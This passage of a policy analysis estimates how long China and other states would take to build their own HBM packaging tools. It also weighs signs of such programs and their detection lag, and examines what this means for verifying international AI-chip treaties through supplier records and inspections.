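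Foreign progress matters more to a company than to a cut-off state. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) that Chinese chipmakers had been two generations behind for ten years. They kept improving, but so did the leaders. On the middle estimate, China would be making HBM on its own tools in early 2030, probably a kind that the leaders could already make in 2026. That would count as successful replication, even though the memory would sell poorly abroad. If the state insisted on matching the latest foreign memory, it might have to switch to hybrid bonding and redo much of the development.

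AI could shorten development, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much it has done so for packaging tools. American Affairs suggests that AI design tools could help Chinese engineers learn faster in EUV lithography, without giving any figures. The effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up:

time with AI = time without AI × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI made 40 per cent of the work four times as fast (invented figures), development would take 30 per cent less time, and the middle estimate for China's longest path would fall by about four and a half months. AI is most likely to speed up control software, simulation and the analysis of failed bonds. An eight-month heater test would still take eight months, though better simulation might reduce the number of tests. Hanwha did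 much of its development before AI could write complex software, so its record may overstate how long future programs will take.

### How wide the ranges should be

The totals in the table are too extreme to use as likely ranges, because they apply only if every stage goes well or every stage goes badly. If the stages vary independently, the total's deviation from its midpoint is the square root of the sum of the squares of each stage's deviation from its own midpoint. That gives about 2.4 to 5.4 years for China and 8 to 16.5 years for a state with little tool industry.

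However, the stages are not fully independent. A heater that wears out quickly would delay development, fail qualification and then leave the fleet short of parts. Wider ranges are therefore more realistic, at two to six years for China and seven to eighteen for the other state. There is perhaps a four in five chance that China's true figure lies within its range. The second range is less certain because it relies on the histories of companies that were in no hurry.

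China's most likely figure is also slightly higher than the table's 3.25 years, at around three and a half years, because the stages can overrun by more than they can finish early. If China kept its access to European and Japanese parts, heaters and spindles would pose much less risk, and the figure could fall to about two and a half years.

Most of the uncertainty for China comes from the longest development path. If a Chinese bonder with a domestic heater ran for a year on one of CXMT's HBM lines, an estimate of four years would start to look pessimistic.

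## Signs that a state is building its own packaging tools

If a Chinese bonder ran for a year on one of CXMT's lines, the toolmaker would probably publicize it to sell more. If the government ordered everyone involved to keep quiet, outsiders might not find out for years. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warning signs of a treaty violation to be both early and reliable. Most signs of toolmaking are only one or the other. Patents and job advertisements appear early but have many innocent explanations, while factory tests are more convincing but come late.

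### What a program leaves in view

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has a reference work for a similar problem, called the Physical Model. It lists the equipment, materials and techniques used in each step of the nuclear fuel cycle. Reed and Feldman (2021) explain in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* that the model rates each item as a strong, medium or weak sign, depending on how specific the item is to that step. The table uses the same scale for signs of a bonder program. The table's ratings are judgements, because there seem to be no statistics on how often each sign appears.

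| Sign | When it appears | Who can see it | Innocent activity that looks the same | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and patents | Often years before a prototype | Anyone, after a delay | University research; patents meant to block rivals | Weak |
| Hiring | Before and during work on a prototype | Job seekers, the engineers whom recruiters approach, their employers | Expansion at any maker of precision machines | Weak |
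| Imports of precision parts | Prototype; more during fleet build-up | Parts makers and customs officers in exporting countries | Production of machine tools, printers or medical devices | Weak |
| Trade-show exhibits | Working prototype | Visitors, rivals, the press | Marketing of bonders for simpler chips | Medium |
| Company filings | Prototype onwards, often months late | Anyone | Development of ordinary die bonders | Medium |
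| Customer test reports | Qualification | The toolmaker and customer, sometimes the press | Tests on a simpler product | Strong if the product is HBM |
| Tenders | Qualification and fleet build-up | Anyone, if the buyer publishes them | Replacement of old machines in ordinary packaging | Medium |
| Falling imports of foreign tools | Fleet build-up or later | Foreign toolmakers, customs officers | Weak demand, or stockpiling the year before | Weak |

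Reed and Feldman suggest also rating how necessary each item is. Engineers can make the rotor of a uranium centrifuge from a special steel or from carbon fibre, so neither material is essential. A bonder can hardly work without a position encoder, but thousands of other machines need one too. An analyst would therefore learn very little from seeing encoder imports, but seeing none would be some reason to doubt that a state without its own encoder makers was building bonders.

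The strength of a sign can also depend on where it turns up. A test bench that heats and cools a small ceramic plate millions of times would be a fairly strong sign of bonder development if it turned up at a machine maker, but a much weaker one at a ceramics company, because such plates have other uses.

Patents can give the earliest public warning. China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. A Huawei application on EUV lithography, whose number dates it to 2021, was already public when DIGITIMES described it in late 2022, three years before the press reported China's prototype EUV scanner. But the delay can be much longer. Huawei filed another application, on printing very fine wiring with older lithography, in June 2022, and Li's *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV* described it as newly released in December 2025. Patent counts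 are less useful because they can include unrelated tools. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to Daily Sabah, but that total covers every kind of machine it makes.

Some secret projects hire through public advertisements. Reuters found that in March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun that had worked on the EUV prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, with research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000). Private approaches to engineers can be an earlier sign. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been contacting them since at least 2020. If engineers at Hanmi or Besi reported such approaches, their employer could learn of a bonder program before any government did.

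Tenders come later but give prices and quantities. Chinese state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million), according to public procurement data cited by Daily Sabah. The average order was worth less than $300,000, so most must have been for parts or very simple machines. An analyst who counted the orders without checking their value would badly overestimate China's progress.

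A government can also close off tenders as a source of evidence. *Weekly news roundup*, by Chen, mentions a March 2025 proposal by Chinese lawmakers to make semiconductor purchases anonymous. Beijing's 50 per cent rule for domestic equipment works against such secrecy, because chipmakers have to use tenders to prove that they meet it.

Trade shows are the easiest place to see new machines, but exhibitors choose what to display. TrendForce reported that SiCarrier, a start-up with links to Huawei, unveiled more than thirty tools for jobs including deposition and optical inspection. A visitor could learn which markets the company wanted to enter from such a display, but not how many of the machines worked.

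Tests at a customer's factory are better evidence, because the customer gives up production time for them. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion scanners, which print through a film of water and are a generation older than EUV machines. The equivalent for a bonder would be a report that a named memory maker was using it to stack HBM. Such reports often come only from insiders, such as the two who told Reuters that Naura was testing etchers on an advanced line at SMIC.

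Falling imports are the last sign to appear and one of the hardest to interpret. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) reports that China's imports of chip equipment were still growing in early 2026, though more slowly, and describes buyers adjusting to costs, policy and export restrictions. Any of those could reduce imports of bonders even if no Chinese tools replaced them. A new domestic tool may also have little effect on imports at first. James puts Chinese output of DUV scanners, the class that includes immersion machines, at five a year, against 130 for ASML. After a complete cut-off, imports would fall to zero whether or not the state was building its own tools, so this sign would be useless when outsiders most wanted it.

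### Open and secret programs

Most of these signs exist because commercial toolmakers want to be noticed. They exhibit to find customers, publish results to satisfy investors and advertise to hire engineers. Nearly everything outsiders know about PrecisioNext, Quick Intelligent and SBT comes from these activities.

A secret program doesn't need publicity if a government can pay for it and guarantee it customers. Reuters reported that recruits to the EUV project received identification cards in false names, and that even former colleagues had to use the aliases at work. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying parts, so trade records are weaker evidence.

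Secrecy also slows a program, because engineers take longer to fix a fault they can't discuss with an outside supplier, and yield improves slowly on a small hidden production line. A state would therefore have good reason to develop its bonders openly, as China is doing, and hide only how it uses some of them.

### Why satellite images are weak evidence

A factory that builds bonders is an ordinary workshop. As an example with invented figures, suppose it builds a hundred machines a year, and each takes three months to build, needs 20 square metres of floor and draws 10 kilowatts during testing. About 25 machines would be under construction at any time. They would fit into 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts, and would draw 250 kilowatts if all were tested at once.

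Data centres are much easier to find, but small ones are still hard to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, forty times as much as this factory, mainly because they have large cooling plants. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, its electricity use is no different from that of millions of other commercial customers.

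A bonder factory should be even harder to identify, since it needs no unusual cooling. Making DRAM wafers takes a very large building with a heavy power supply, so a memory factory is visible in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the bonders inside are Korean or Chinese.

### Combining weak signs

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new sign on the probability that a program exists. It is simplest in terms of odds:

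new odds = old odds × (share of real programs with the sign ÷ share of innocent cases with the sign)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability that a state has a bonder program, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of states with a program and 20 per cent of states without one. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have a program and 900 would not. The sign would appear in 80 of the first group and 180 of the second. Of the 260 states with the sign, 80, or 31 per cent, would have a program, so an innocent explanation would be more likely even with a fairly good sign.

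If a second independent sign is equally strong, it appears in 64 of those 80 real programs and 36 of the 180 innocent cases, so a case showing both signs has a 64 per cent probability of being a real program. A third such sign would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

Signs are often not independent. A trade-show exhibit, a press release and a broker's note may all repeat one company's claim about one machine. If a second sign appears in 90 per cent of the real programs that show the first sign, but also in 60 per cent of the innocent cases that show the first, it raises the probability of a real program from 31 per cent to only 40 per cent.

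Analysts also have to count the signs they looked for and didn't find. A state that isn't building its own tools has a 67 per cent chance of showing at least one of five independent signs of this strength, so analysts who report only the signs they find will raise many false alarms. In the example, one sign that is present and one that is absent cancel out exactly, and the probability returns to 10 per cent.

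Secrecy makes both finding the sign and not finding it weaker evidence. If a secret program shows the sign only 30 per cent of the time, finding it raises the probability of a program from 10 to 14 per cent, and not finding it lowers the probability only to 9 per cent.

A starting probability of 10 per cent would be far too low for whether China is developing bonders, since Chinese companies say they are. It might suit a state with no known bonder makers, or the question of whether China also has a secret program.

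### How long recognition takes

Detection lag is the time between the start of a program and the point when outsiders recognise it with confidence. The IAEA has a related term, "detection time", which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as the maximum time that may pass between the diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. Detection lag is the time actually taken, rather than a limit for inspectors to meet.

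The EUV project is the best-documented case in chipmaking. China began the initiative behind it in 2019, finished the prototype in early 2025 and kept it out of the press until Reuters described it that December. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) covered the disclosure on 17 December. The project therefore became public about six years after the initiative began, but less than a year after the prototype was finished. The six-year figure may be too high, because Reuters gives a start date for the wider initiative, not for the Shenzhen laboratory.

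Outsiders had clues during those years, but also false alarms. In March 2025, two accounts on X posted photographs that supposedly showed Huawei testing parts of an EUV machine in Dongguan. Clarke, in *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025*, noted that the accounts gave no sources and considered their timetable uncertain. Van Gerven (2025), in *The irresistible whispers about China’s semiconductor progress*, was more dismissive. He wrote that there had been many earlier false alarms and that no public evidence showed a Chinese company had mastered even older, simpler scanners.

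Van Gerven was right to doubt the rumour, which predicted mass production in 2026. But the Shenzhen prototype was probably already finished both then and in April, when ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. Later events also weakened the argument from older scanners. By July 2026 Chinese immersion scanners were moving beyond prototypes towards limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Experts who have seen many false alarms reasonably give little weight to the next one, which makes them slow to recognise a real program.

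The six-year lag is a poor forecast for a bonder program because it measures when the press and public found out, and intelligence agencies may have known much earlier. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, though Reuters does not report whether the Dutch knew about the prototype. The case is also subject to selection bias, because nobody can measure the lag of a program that is still secret.

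A bonder program could stay hidden longer than an EUV program because it needs fewer people. Reuters describes thousands of engineers on the EUV project. If 3,000 people (an invented figure) worked on it for six years before the press found out, that was one leak in 18,000 person-years. At the same rate, a team of 100 would take 180 years to produce one leak. The comparison is crude, since the EUV team presumably grew over time and most members knew only their own part, but it suggests that outsiders can't count on a leak from a small development team. Journalists are also less likely to look for a secret bonder than for a secret EUV scanner.

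Discovery would become more likely once the state installed the machines, because operators, maintenance staff and material suppliers at a memory factory would see an unfamiliar bonder every day. A program that took four years to reach volume production might therefore be discovered in its third or fourth year, well after the prototype but before the fleet was complete.

Even commercial programs can go unnoticed for a long time at the start, because a company has little reason to announce a machine it can't yet sell. Hanwha worked on its thermocompression bonder for about four years before launching it, though its rivals may have heard about the work sooner.

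### Knowing what the tools are for

Proof that a state has built its own bonders does not show that it is making undeclared AI chips, because the same machine can stack memory for a declared factory or a hidden one. If an analyst is 95 per cent sure that the tools exist and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state with such tools would use them for undeclared production, the probability of undeclared production with them is only 9.5 per cent.

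Nuclear experts face the same difficulty with equipment that has peaceful uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) proposed a "firewall" between activities strongly linked to weapons and clearly peaceful ones. It proposed judging activities in between by how open the state was about them and what reassurance the state offered. HBM bonders belong in this middle group because every memory maker that wants to sell HBM needs them.

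Comparing the number of bonders with declared output would help only a little, because a million twelve-high stacks a year might take three bonders or thirty, depending on the bond yield. A state that owned thirty and declared a million stacks might have a low yield, or it might have improved its yield and be making several million more in secret. To tell which, inspectors would need to know the yield, which manufacturers guard closely.

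People who work on the program may be the best source on its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective at checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

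Even a willing informant might know only part of what is happening. An engineer at the toolmaker could report that forty bonders had left the workshop but not know where they went. An operator who counted the finished stacks at the packaging plant might not know whether the government had declared them.

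## Using replication time to design treaty verification

Evidence that a state is building its own bonders helps other governments only if it reaches them in time to act. Governments that watch foreign toolmakers won't see a domestic program in the sales records, but they benefit from the years it takes. How much they benefit depends on how soon they notice it:

warning time = replication time − detection lag

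Watching suppliers gives useful warning only if the warning time exceeds the response time, which is how long the other parties need to confirm that the program exists, agree on a response and make it work.

Suppose replication takes 4 years, outsiders recognise the program after 2.5 years, and the response takes 1 year. The warning time is then 1.5 years, six months longer than the response needs. If recognition takes 3.5 years, the warning time is only six months, and the state reaches volume production halfway through the response.

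The response could well need a full year. The MATCH Act would give the American government 150 or 240 days just to persuade allies to adopt matching export controls. Inspections would come before those negotiations, and sanctions would take time to have an effect.

Slow programs give more warning than fast ones, even if outsiders are no better at spotting them. A four-year program to build a bonder might be discovered in its third or fourth year. If outsiders typically recognise a program three-quarters of the way through, the warning time is a quarter of the replication time. A response that takes one year would then be finished in time only if replication takes more than four years.

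| Case | Replication time (years) | Warning time | Left after a one-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, low | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| China, most likely | 3.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| China, high | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Little tool industry, low | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Little tool industry, middle | 11 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

On these assumptions, supplier monitoring falls just short for China but works for a state with little tool industry. The assumption that outsiders would recognise the program three-quarters of the way through is a guess. If they recognised it 70 per cent of the way through, monitoring would just work in the most likely Chinese case.

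### How little production a cheater needs

These replication times measure how long a state would take to reach volume production for a whole AI industry, but a state that wanted to break a treaty might need only one or two bonders. A bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour for 6,000 hours a year can start 500,000 twelve-high stacks a year. If each bond had a 90 per cent chance of success, a yield that would ruin a commercial memory maker, about 141,000 of those stacks would work. That is enough for nearly 18,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. A state that cheated could therefore skip most of the time needed to build a fleet of bonders, cutting the most likely figure for China from 3.5 years to a little under 3.

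Eighteen thousand accelerators would seriously breach the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit. If the 18,000 accelerators were as powerful as H100s and worked together as efficiently, they would reach it in about 16 hours. Accelerators a tenth as powerful would take less than a week.

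A state that already owns foreign bonders may not need to replicate them. It could move one out of a declared plant, or leave it there and run undeclared dies through it at night. The parties therefore have to calculate the warning time for the cheater's fastest route, which for China is probably using an imported machine. A treaty would need an inventory of existing bonders from its first day. Past sales records from Hanmi, ASMPT and Besi could be more useful for checking that inventory than future records for detecting new programs.

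The cheater would also need memory dies and logic dies. One bonder running at this rate uses the good memory dies from about 1,100 wafers a month, or 3,200 if only 35 per cent of dies pass their tests. Either number is less than 1 per cent of CXMT's expected capacity, so a factory could plausibly hide the loss as scrap. But HBM makers cut the vias in the memory factory, so inspectors there could count the wafers that pass through the via etchers. That would be a better check than looking for a single bonder in an unknown building.

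### The comparison with nuclear breakout

Arms control experts use a similar measure, breakout time, for nuclear weapons. It is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks were meant to extend it to about a year.

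A one-year breakout time was useful because inspectors could expect to detect a breakout early. They had frequent access to Iran's declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA generally aims to detect a diversion of weapons-usable uranium within about a month, which would leave roughly eleven months to respond. A four-year bonder program that outsiders recognise after 3.5 years leaves only six months, although it takes four times as long as the breakout.

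Breakout time assumes that the state uses plants inspectors already know about. A secret enrichment plant is a closer parallel to a secret bonder program, and no one can calculate its warning time as confidently. Parties that want a dependable margin would probably gain more by bringing bonders under inspection, which shortens the detection lag, than by trying to lengthen replication time.

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires. Nobody knows how many accelerators would make an AI system dangerous, and the number falls as training methods improve. The parties would have to choose a number, and a cheater would need less time to reach a lower one. But stacks of memory are further from a dangerous AI system than weapons-grade uranium is from a bomb. The state must still build accelerators, install them and train a model, and other checks could catch it during those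 months.

### Whether the supply chain is still narrow

Most treaty proposals assume that only a few companies can supply the essential parts of an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to halt production if necessary, because only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and ASML alone makes EUV scanners.

That fairly describes the world market but no longer describes what China can make. CXMT has produced small quantities of HBM3E at poor yield, and Huawei ships accelerator memory under its own name. China can also make AI chips despite an EUV monopoly. American Affairs describes SMIC using older ASML scanners beyond their intended use to make Huawei's most advanced designs, often at low and inconsistent yield. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend accelerators this way.

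A fourth memory maker would not by itself defeat a treaty, because if China joined, inspectors could visit CXMT as they would visit SK hynix. Having the memory maker, the logic factory and the toolmakers all in the same country would be a greater difficulty, because no foreign company's records would show transactions between them.

The proposals also assume that nobody could build a second supply chain in secret. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise argue that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years and to weaken as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

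Their argument is convincing for logic and memory factories but much weaker for packaging, because a line with a few bonders and grinders could fit inside an existing plant. If a Chinese cheater could divert 1 per cent of the wafers from a declared memory factory, it would not have to build a secret one and would need a secret site only for the last few steps. Koopmanschap and Barten see equipment tracking mainly as a way to strengthen controls later, when the threshold for a violation has fallen.

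Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what would happen if the supply chain spread out. He rates losing the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse, because every additional factory is another place to monitor and untracked chips make advances in training methods more dangerous. He advises governments to send chipmaking equipment only to states that are likely to comply with verification. Bonders support his concern about reversibility, because a government can block further sales but can't take back what Chinese engineers have learned from operating them.

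### How the draft treaty handles equipment

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further than most on equipment, explicitly counting advanced-packaging tools as AI chip manufacturing equipment. Sales of chips between members would normally be approved, but each sale of equipment would require unanimous consent from the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would have to consider whether the buyer might divert the tool or later withdraw from the treaty. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no party could build up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving.

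Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on chipmaking equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is one of the six that do not, though it does include factory inspections and tracking of chip production. A treaty built on those measures would keep its main protection when China learned to make bonders, but inspectors would need access to every relevant factory.

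The draft's equipment rule covers sales within a country as well as between countries. If PrecisioNext wanted to sell a bonder to CXMT, another Chinese company, the United States could veto the sale. On paper, that would solve much of the problem of domestic replication, but China seems very unlikely to agree to it while its government tells chipmakers to buy half their new equipment from domestic suppliers.

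Companies could also get around the rule in two ways. First, a memory maker that built bonders for its own use would not be selling or transferring anything, so inspectors would have to rely on the draft's more general power to monitor "key inputs" to chip production. Second, the draft leaves sales of equipment for ordinary chips unrestricted among members, so a company could buy a die bonder for optical modules and fit it with a better heater. Whether the treaty covered that machine would depend on a detailed equipment list that the parties have yet to write.

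If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes another version of the treaty, proposes banning all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production proved infeasible. Inspectors would then have to establish only that no HBM was leaving a factory, not whether the amount was right. But the ban would not make a secret packaging line easier to find, and the world would lose the legitimate uses of the chips.

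### Two different decades

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. China's two to six years for packaging tools is consistent with that estimate, because packaging is only one part of the chain. However, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead let existing factories keep running under supervision, so a party that withdrew would start with its memory factories, bonders and engineers in place.

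The other estimate of a decade comes from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and audit each other's data centres and chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners think the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

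That decade is how long hidden chips would take to become dangerous, assuming inspectors control the supply of new ones, and is not a replication time. Astral Codex Ten calls that control "easy" because only a few factories make AI chips, and lists TSMC, Intel and SMIC as examples. All three make logic chips, and the list omits the memory makers and packaging lines that a cheater would also need.

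New production would shorten the decade, but only slightly at first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 1.5 per cent is about 300,000. Those would provide 3 million chip-years over ten years. If a secret packaging line began operating after four years and added 50,000 equally good chips a year (an invented figure), the project would reach 3 million chip-years after about 8.4 years instead of 10. The calculation leaves out better training methods, which would shorten both periods.

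It also assumes that the hidden chips last ten years, but Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years. If most of the hidden chips wore out by the sixth year, the project would fail without new ones, so controls on production would matter more as the agreement aged.

In a treaty's early years, existing chips are a bigger danger than secretly made ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). A secret line making 18,000 accelerators a year would need nearly 37 years to match the middle figure, even if each accelerator were as good as an H100. Verification under a new treaty should therefore focus more on finding existing chips than home-made bonders.

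The planners also consider an open collapse of the agreement more likely than successful cheating. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, written on their behalf, gives about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or degrades badly by then. If these estimates are right, the parties should care at least as much about how quickly a state could expand production after leaving as about whether it could hide a small production line while still a member.

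One contributor to the scenario would rather slow AI mainly by restricting the supply of computing, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Packaging tools would matter more under that approach. Fifteen years is long enough for China to replicate every tool discussed here, and for some less experienced states to do so too.

### Supplier records as a barrier or an alarm

Governments could use their influence over foreign toolmakers either to stop a state from getting bonders or to learn where its bonders are. These uses conflict because if a toolmaker such as Hanmi is barred from selling to China, its records will contain no new information about Chinese production.

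A sales ban delays production only until the state has its own tools, and it gives domestic toolmakers the customers they need to improve. Bans also don't stop every sale. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that companies that are now restricted accounted for 45 per cent of the combined China revenue of four of five major toolmakers in 2022 to 2024, and that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes. McGuire argues that controls on named companies can't keep up with China's construction and complex corporate structures, and recommends countrywide restrictions instead.

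If the treaty were meant to work as an alarm, it would allow sales as long as the toolmaker reported every machine's serial number, location and service visits. These sales would probably lengthen replication time by keeping customers away from domestic toolmakers, and they would keep the buyer dependent on foreign engineers. If a state expelled those engineers, the other parties would know that day, and the state's production might begin to suffer within months.

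But the state would get better bonders in the meantime, and its operators would learn to maintain them. A government that expects the treaty to collapse within a few years would have good reason to prefer the barrier, while one that expects it to last could get more from the alarm.

Reports have to track each machine rather than its buyer. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that moves wafers between them. Only one is on the US Entity List, so a tool delivered legally to the other can still work on restricted chips. A bonder is even easier to misuse, because it can stack declared and undeclared dies on the same day without being moved. Service records also have gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that weak controls on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted tools running.

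### Supplier records as one check among several

Supplier records need not catch every cheater if other checks can. If the checks are independent,

chance of detection = 1 − (chance that the first check misses × chance that the second misses × …)

Suppose a treaty has three checks, on logic chips, memory and packaging tools, and each has a hypothetical 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret program. Their combined chance of exposing it is 87.5 per cent. If domestic toolmaking cuts the packaging check's chance to 10 per cent, the combined chance falls only to 77.5 per cent. But if the other two checks have only a 20 per cent chance each, the same drop in the packaging check cuts the combined chance from 68 to 42 per cent.

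A weak packaging check is therefore tolerable if inspectors have good access to logic and memory factories, but a serious problem if they don't. The checks may also fail together, because a government that turns inspectors away from its memory factory is unlikely to admit them to its bonder workshop.

### Inspecting domestic toolmakers

If foreign suppliers no longer see a state's purchases, inspecting the state's own toolmakers is the natural replacement. Each toolmaker would declare its workshops and number every bonder, and inspectors would track each machine from assembly to the factory floor. About ten Chinese companies are publicly known to be developing bonders that might suit HBM, so visiting them all would be manageable.

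Finding undeclared workshops would be much harder, because methods for monitoring large facilities would not reveal a small bonder workshop. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* mentions satellite images, reported by the Financial Times, that revealed several large Huawei facilities in Shenzhen. Such images can help inspectors decide which large sites to visit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for new chip factories being built and checking images and electricity use to confirm that closed ones stay closed.

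The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A bonder fits in an ordinary lorry, so inspectors looking for bonders would have to check nearly every vehicle.

Counting bonds may be easier than monitoring everything that passes through the factory gate. Each thermocompression bond requires a burst of heating, so a sealed meter on the heater's power supply could count bonds without revealing the process recipe. Inspectors could compare the count with the number of dies the factory received. The meter would be less useful for SK hynix's batch method, which heats whole stacks at once. It would also need testing against operators' attempts to falsify the count.

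A factory with poor yield could hide good HBM stacks by reporting them as failures. Suppose it starts a million stacks a year and 300,000 work, but it declares only 200,000. The hidden 100,000 would supply 12,500 accelerators. Inspectors could detect this by counting the rejects, since the declaration implies 800,000 and the factory would have only 700,000 unless it made dummies. The draft treaty already requires members to treat broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Extending that rule to failed HBM stacks would close most of this loophole cheaply.

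Toolmakers would object to showing their machines to inspectors from rival countries, and the South Korean leak cases suggest their objection would be reasonable. Harack and colleagues conclude that research and policy work done now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later verification. A bond meter would be a good candidate for this early work, because both sides could take one apart before agreeing to use it.

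### Monitoring key parts

The Iran deal covered centrifuge parts as well as finished centrifuges. Iran had to declare its rotor tubes and bellows, the thin-walled components that spin inside a centrifuge, and the equipment that made them. Inspectors were to monitor the parts and the equipment for 20 years. Since every centrifuge needs a rotor, the number of rotors limited how many centrifuges Iran could hide.

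The method suited centrifuges because Iran needed thousands of its basic model to make a bomb's worth of uranium in a year, so a few unaccounted-for rotors hardly mattered. A cheating chipmaker might need just one or two bonders, so losing track of a few heaters would be a serious problem. The fast heater is also the only bonder part that comes close to being a chokepoint, and it might not be one if Chinese versions prove durable.

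Materials are no better. Filling the 5-micrometre gaps in a million twelve-high stacks takes about 8.5 litres of film, not counting waste, so a state could store several years' supply in a refrigerator.

Monitoring of parts also lasts only as long as the agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Iran ended inspectors' access to its rotor production in 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost track of the rotor stock. Even if access resumed, inspectors could not easily reconstruct what Iran had made in the meantime. A treaty on bonders would have the same weakness, so it should not depend on an unbroken count of parts.

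### Reviews tied to measured progress

A treaty that lets members openly develop their own tools gives less warning each year. Suppose a state needs six years to replicate its tools, outsiders need 3.5 years to notice a secret program, and a response takes one year. The parties start with 1.5 years to spare. If the state openly makes a year's progress each year, it uses up that margin in 18 months without violating the treaty.

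The parties could schedule reviews more often than that and agree in advance on what they would measure. A domestic bonder that had run for a year on an HBM line would be a strong sign that the remaining replication time was short. A domestic heater that survived 3 million cycles would remove one of the main causes of delay. The parties would learn much less from announced prototypes or the overall domestic share of chip equipment.

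The consequences of a review should also be automatic. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change the training limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but not the list of controlled equipment. Either founding member can veto an ordinary change, so China could block a finding that its own progress had made supplier records inadequate. The treaty could avoid that dispute by requiring inspections of domestic toolmakers as soon as a domestic bonder passed the one-year test, provided the parties accepted this clause before anyone knew when it would apply.

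Members would have a reason to hide progress if it triggered more inspections. But a commercial toolmaker has an equally good reason to advertise its progress, and if companies that used to publish customer results suddenly stopped, that would be worth investigating.

### Whether it is already too late for China

China has prototypes of thermocompression bonders, batch orders for hybrid bonders and grinders, and probably a stock of imported machines. No such treaty is in force or close to it, so some of the two to six years of replication time may have passed before one could take effect. On this evidence, monitoring foreign suppliers is already nearly obsolete as a warning that China can make HBM on its own.

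A state with little tool industry would probably need more than ten years to build its own packaging tools, so the method could still cover such states. But hardly any of them make DRAM or advanced logic chips, and without those chips a state could not make AI accelerators however many bonders it had. Supplier records would therefore add real protection mainly against a state that could get finished dies elsewhere and lacked only the means to stack them.

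A better reply is that controls on tools still slow expansion. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. Slowing expansion could be worthwhile for a treaty because, if the agreement collapsed, a China with thirty ageing foreign bonders and an unproven domestic model would take longer to expand than one with three hundred new bonders. The delay might be a year or two, and it would shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved.

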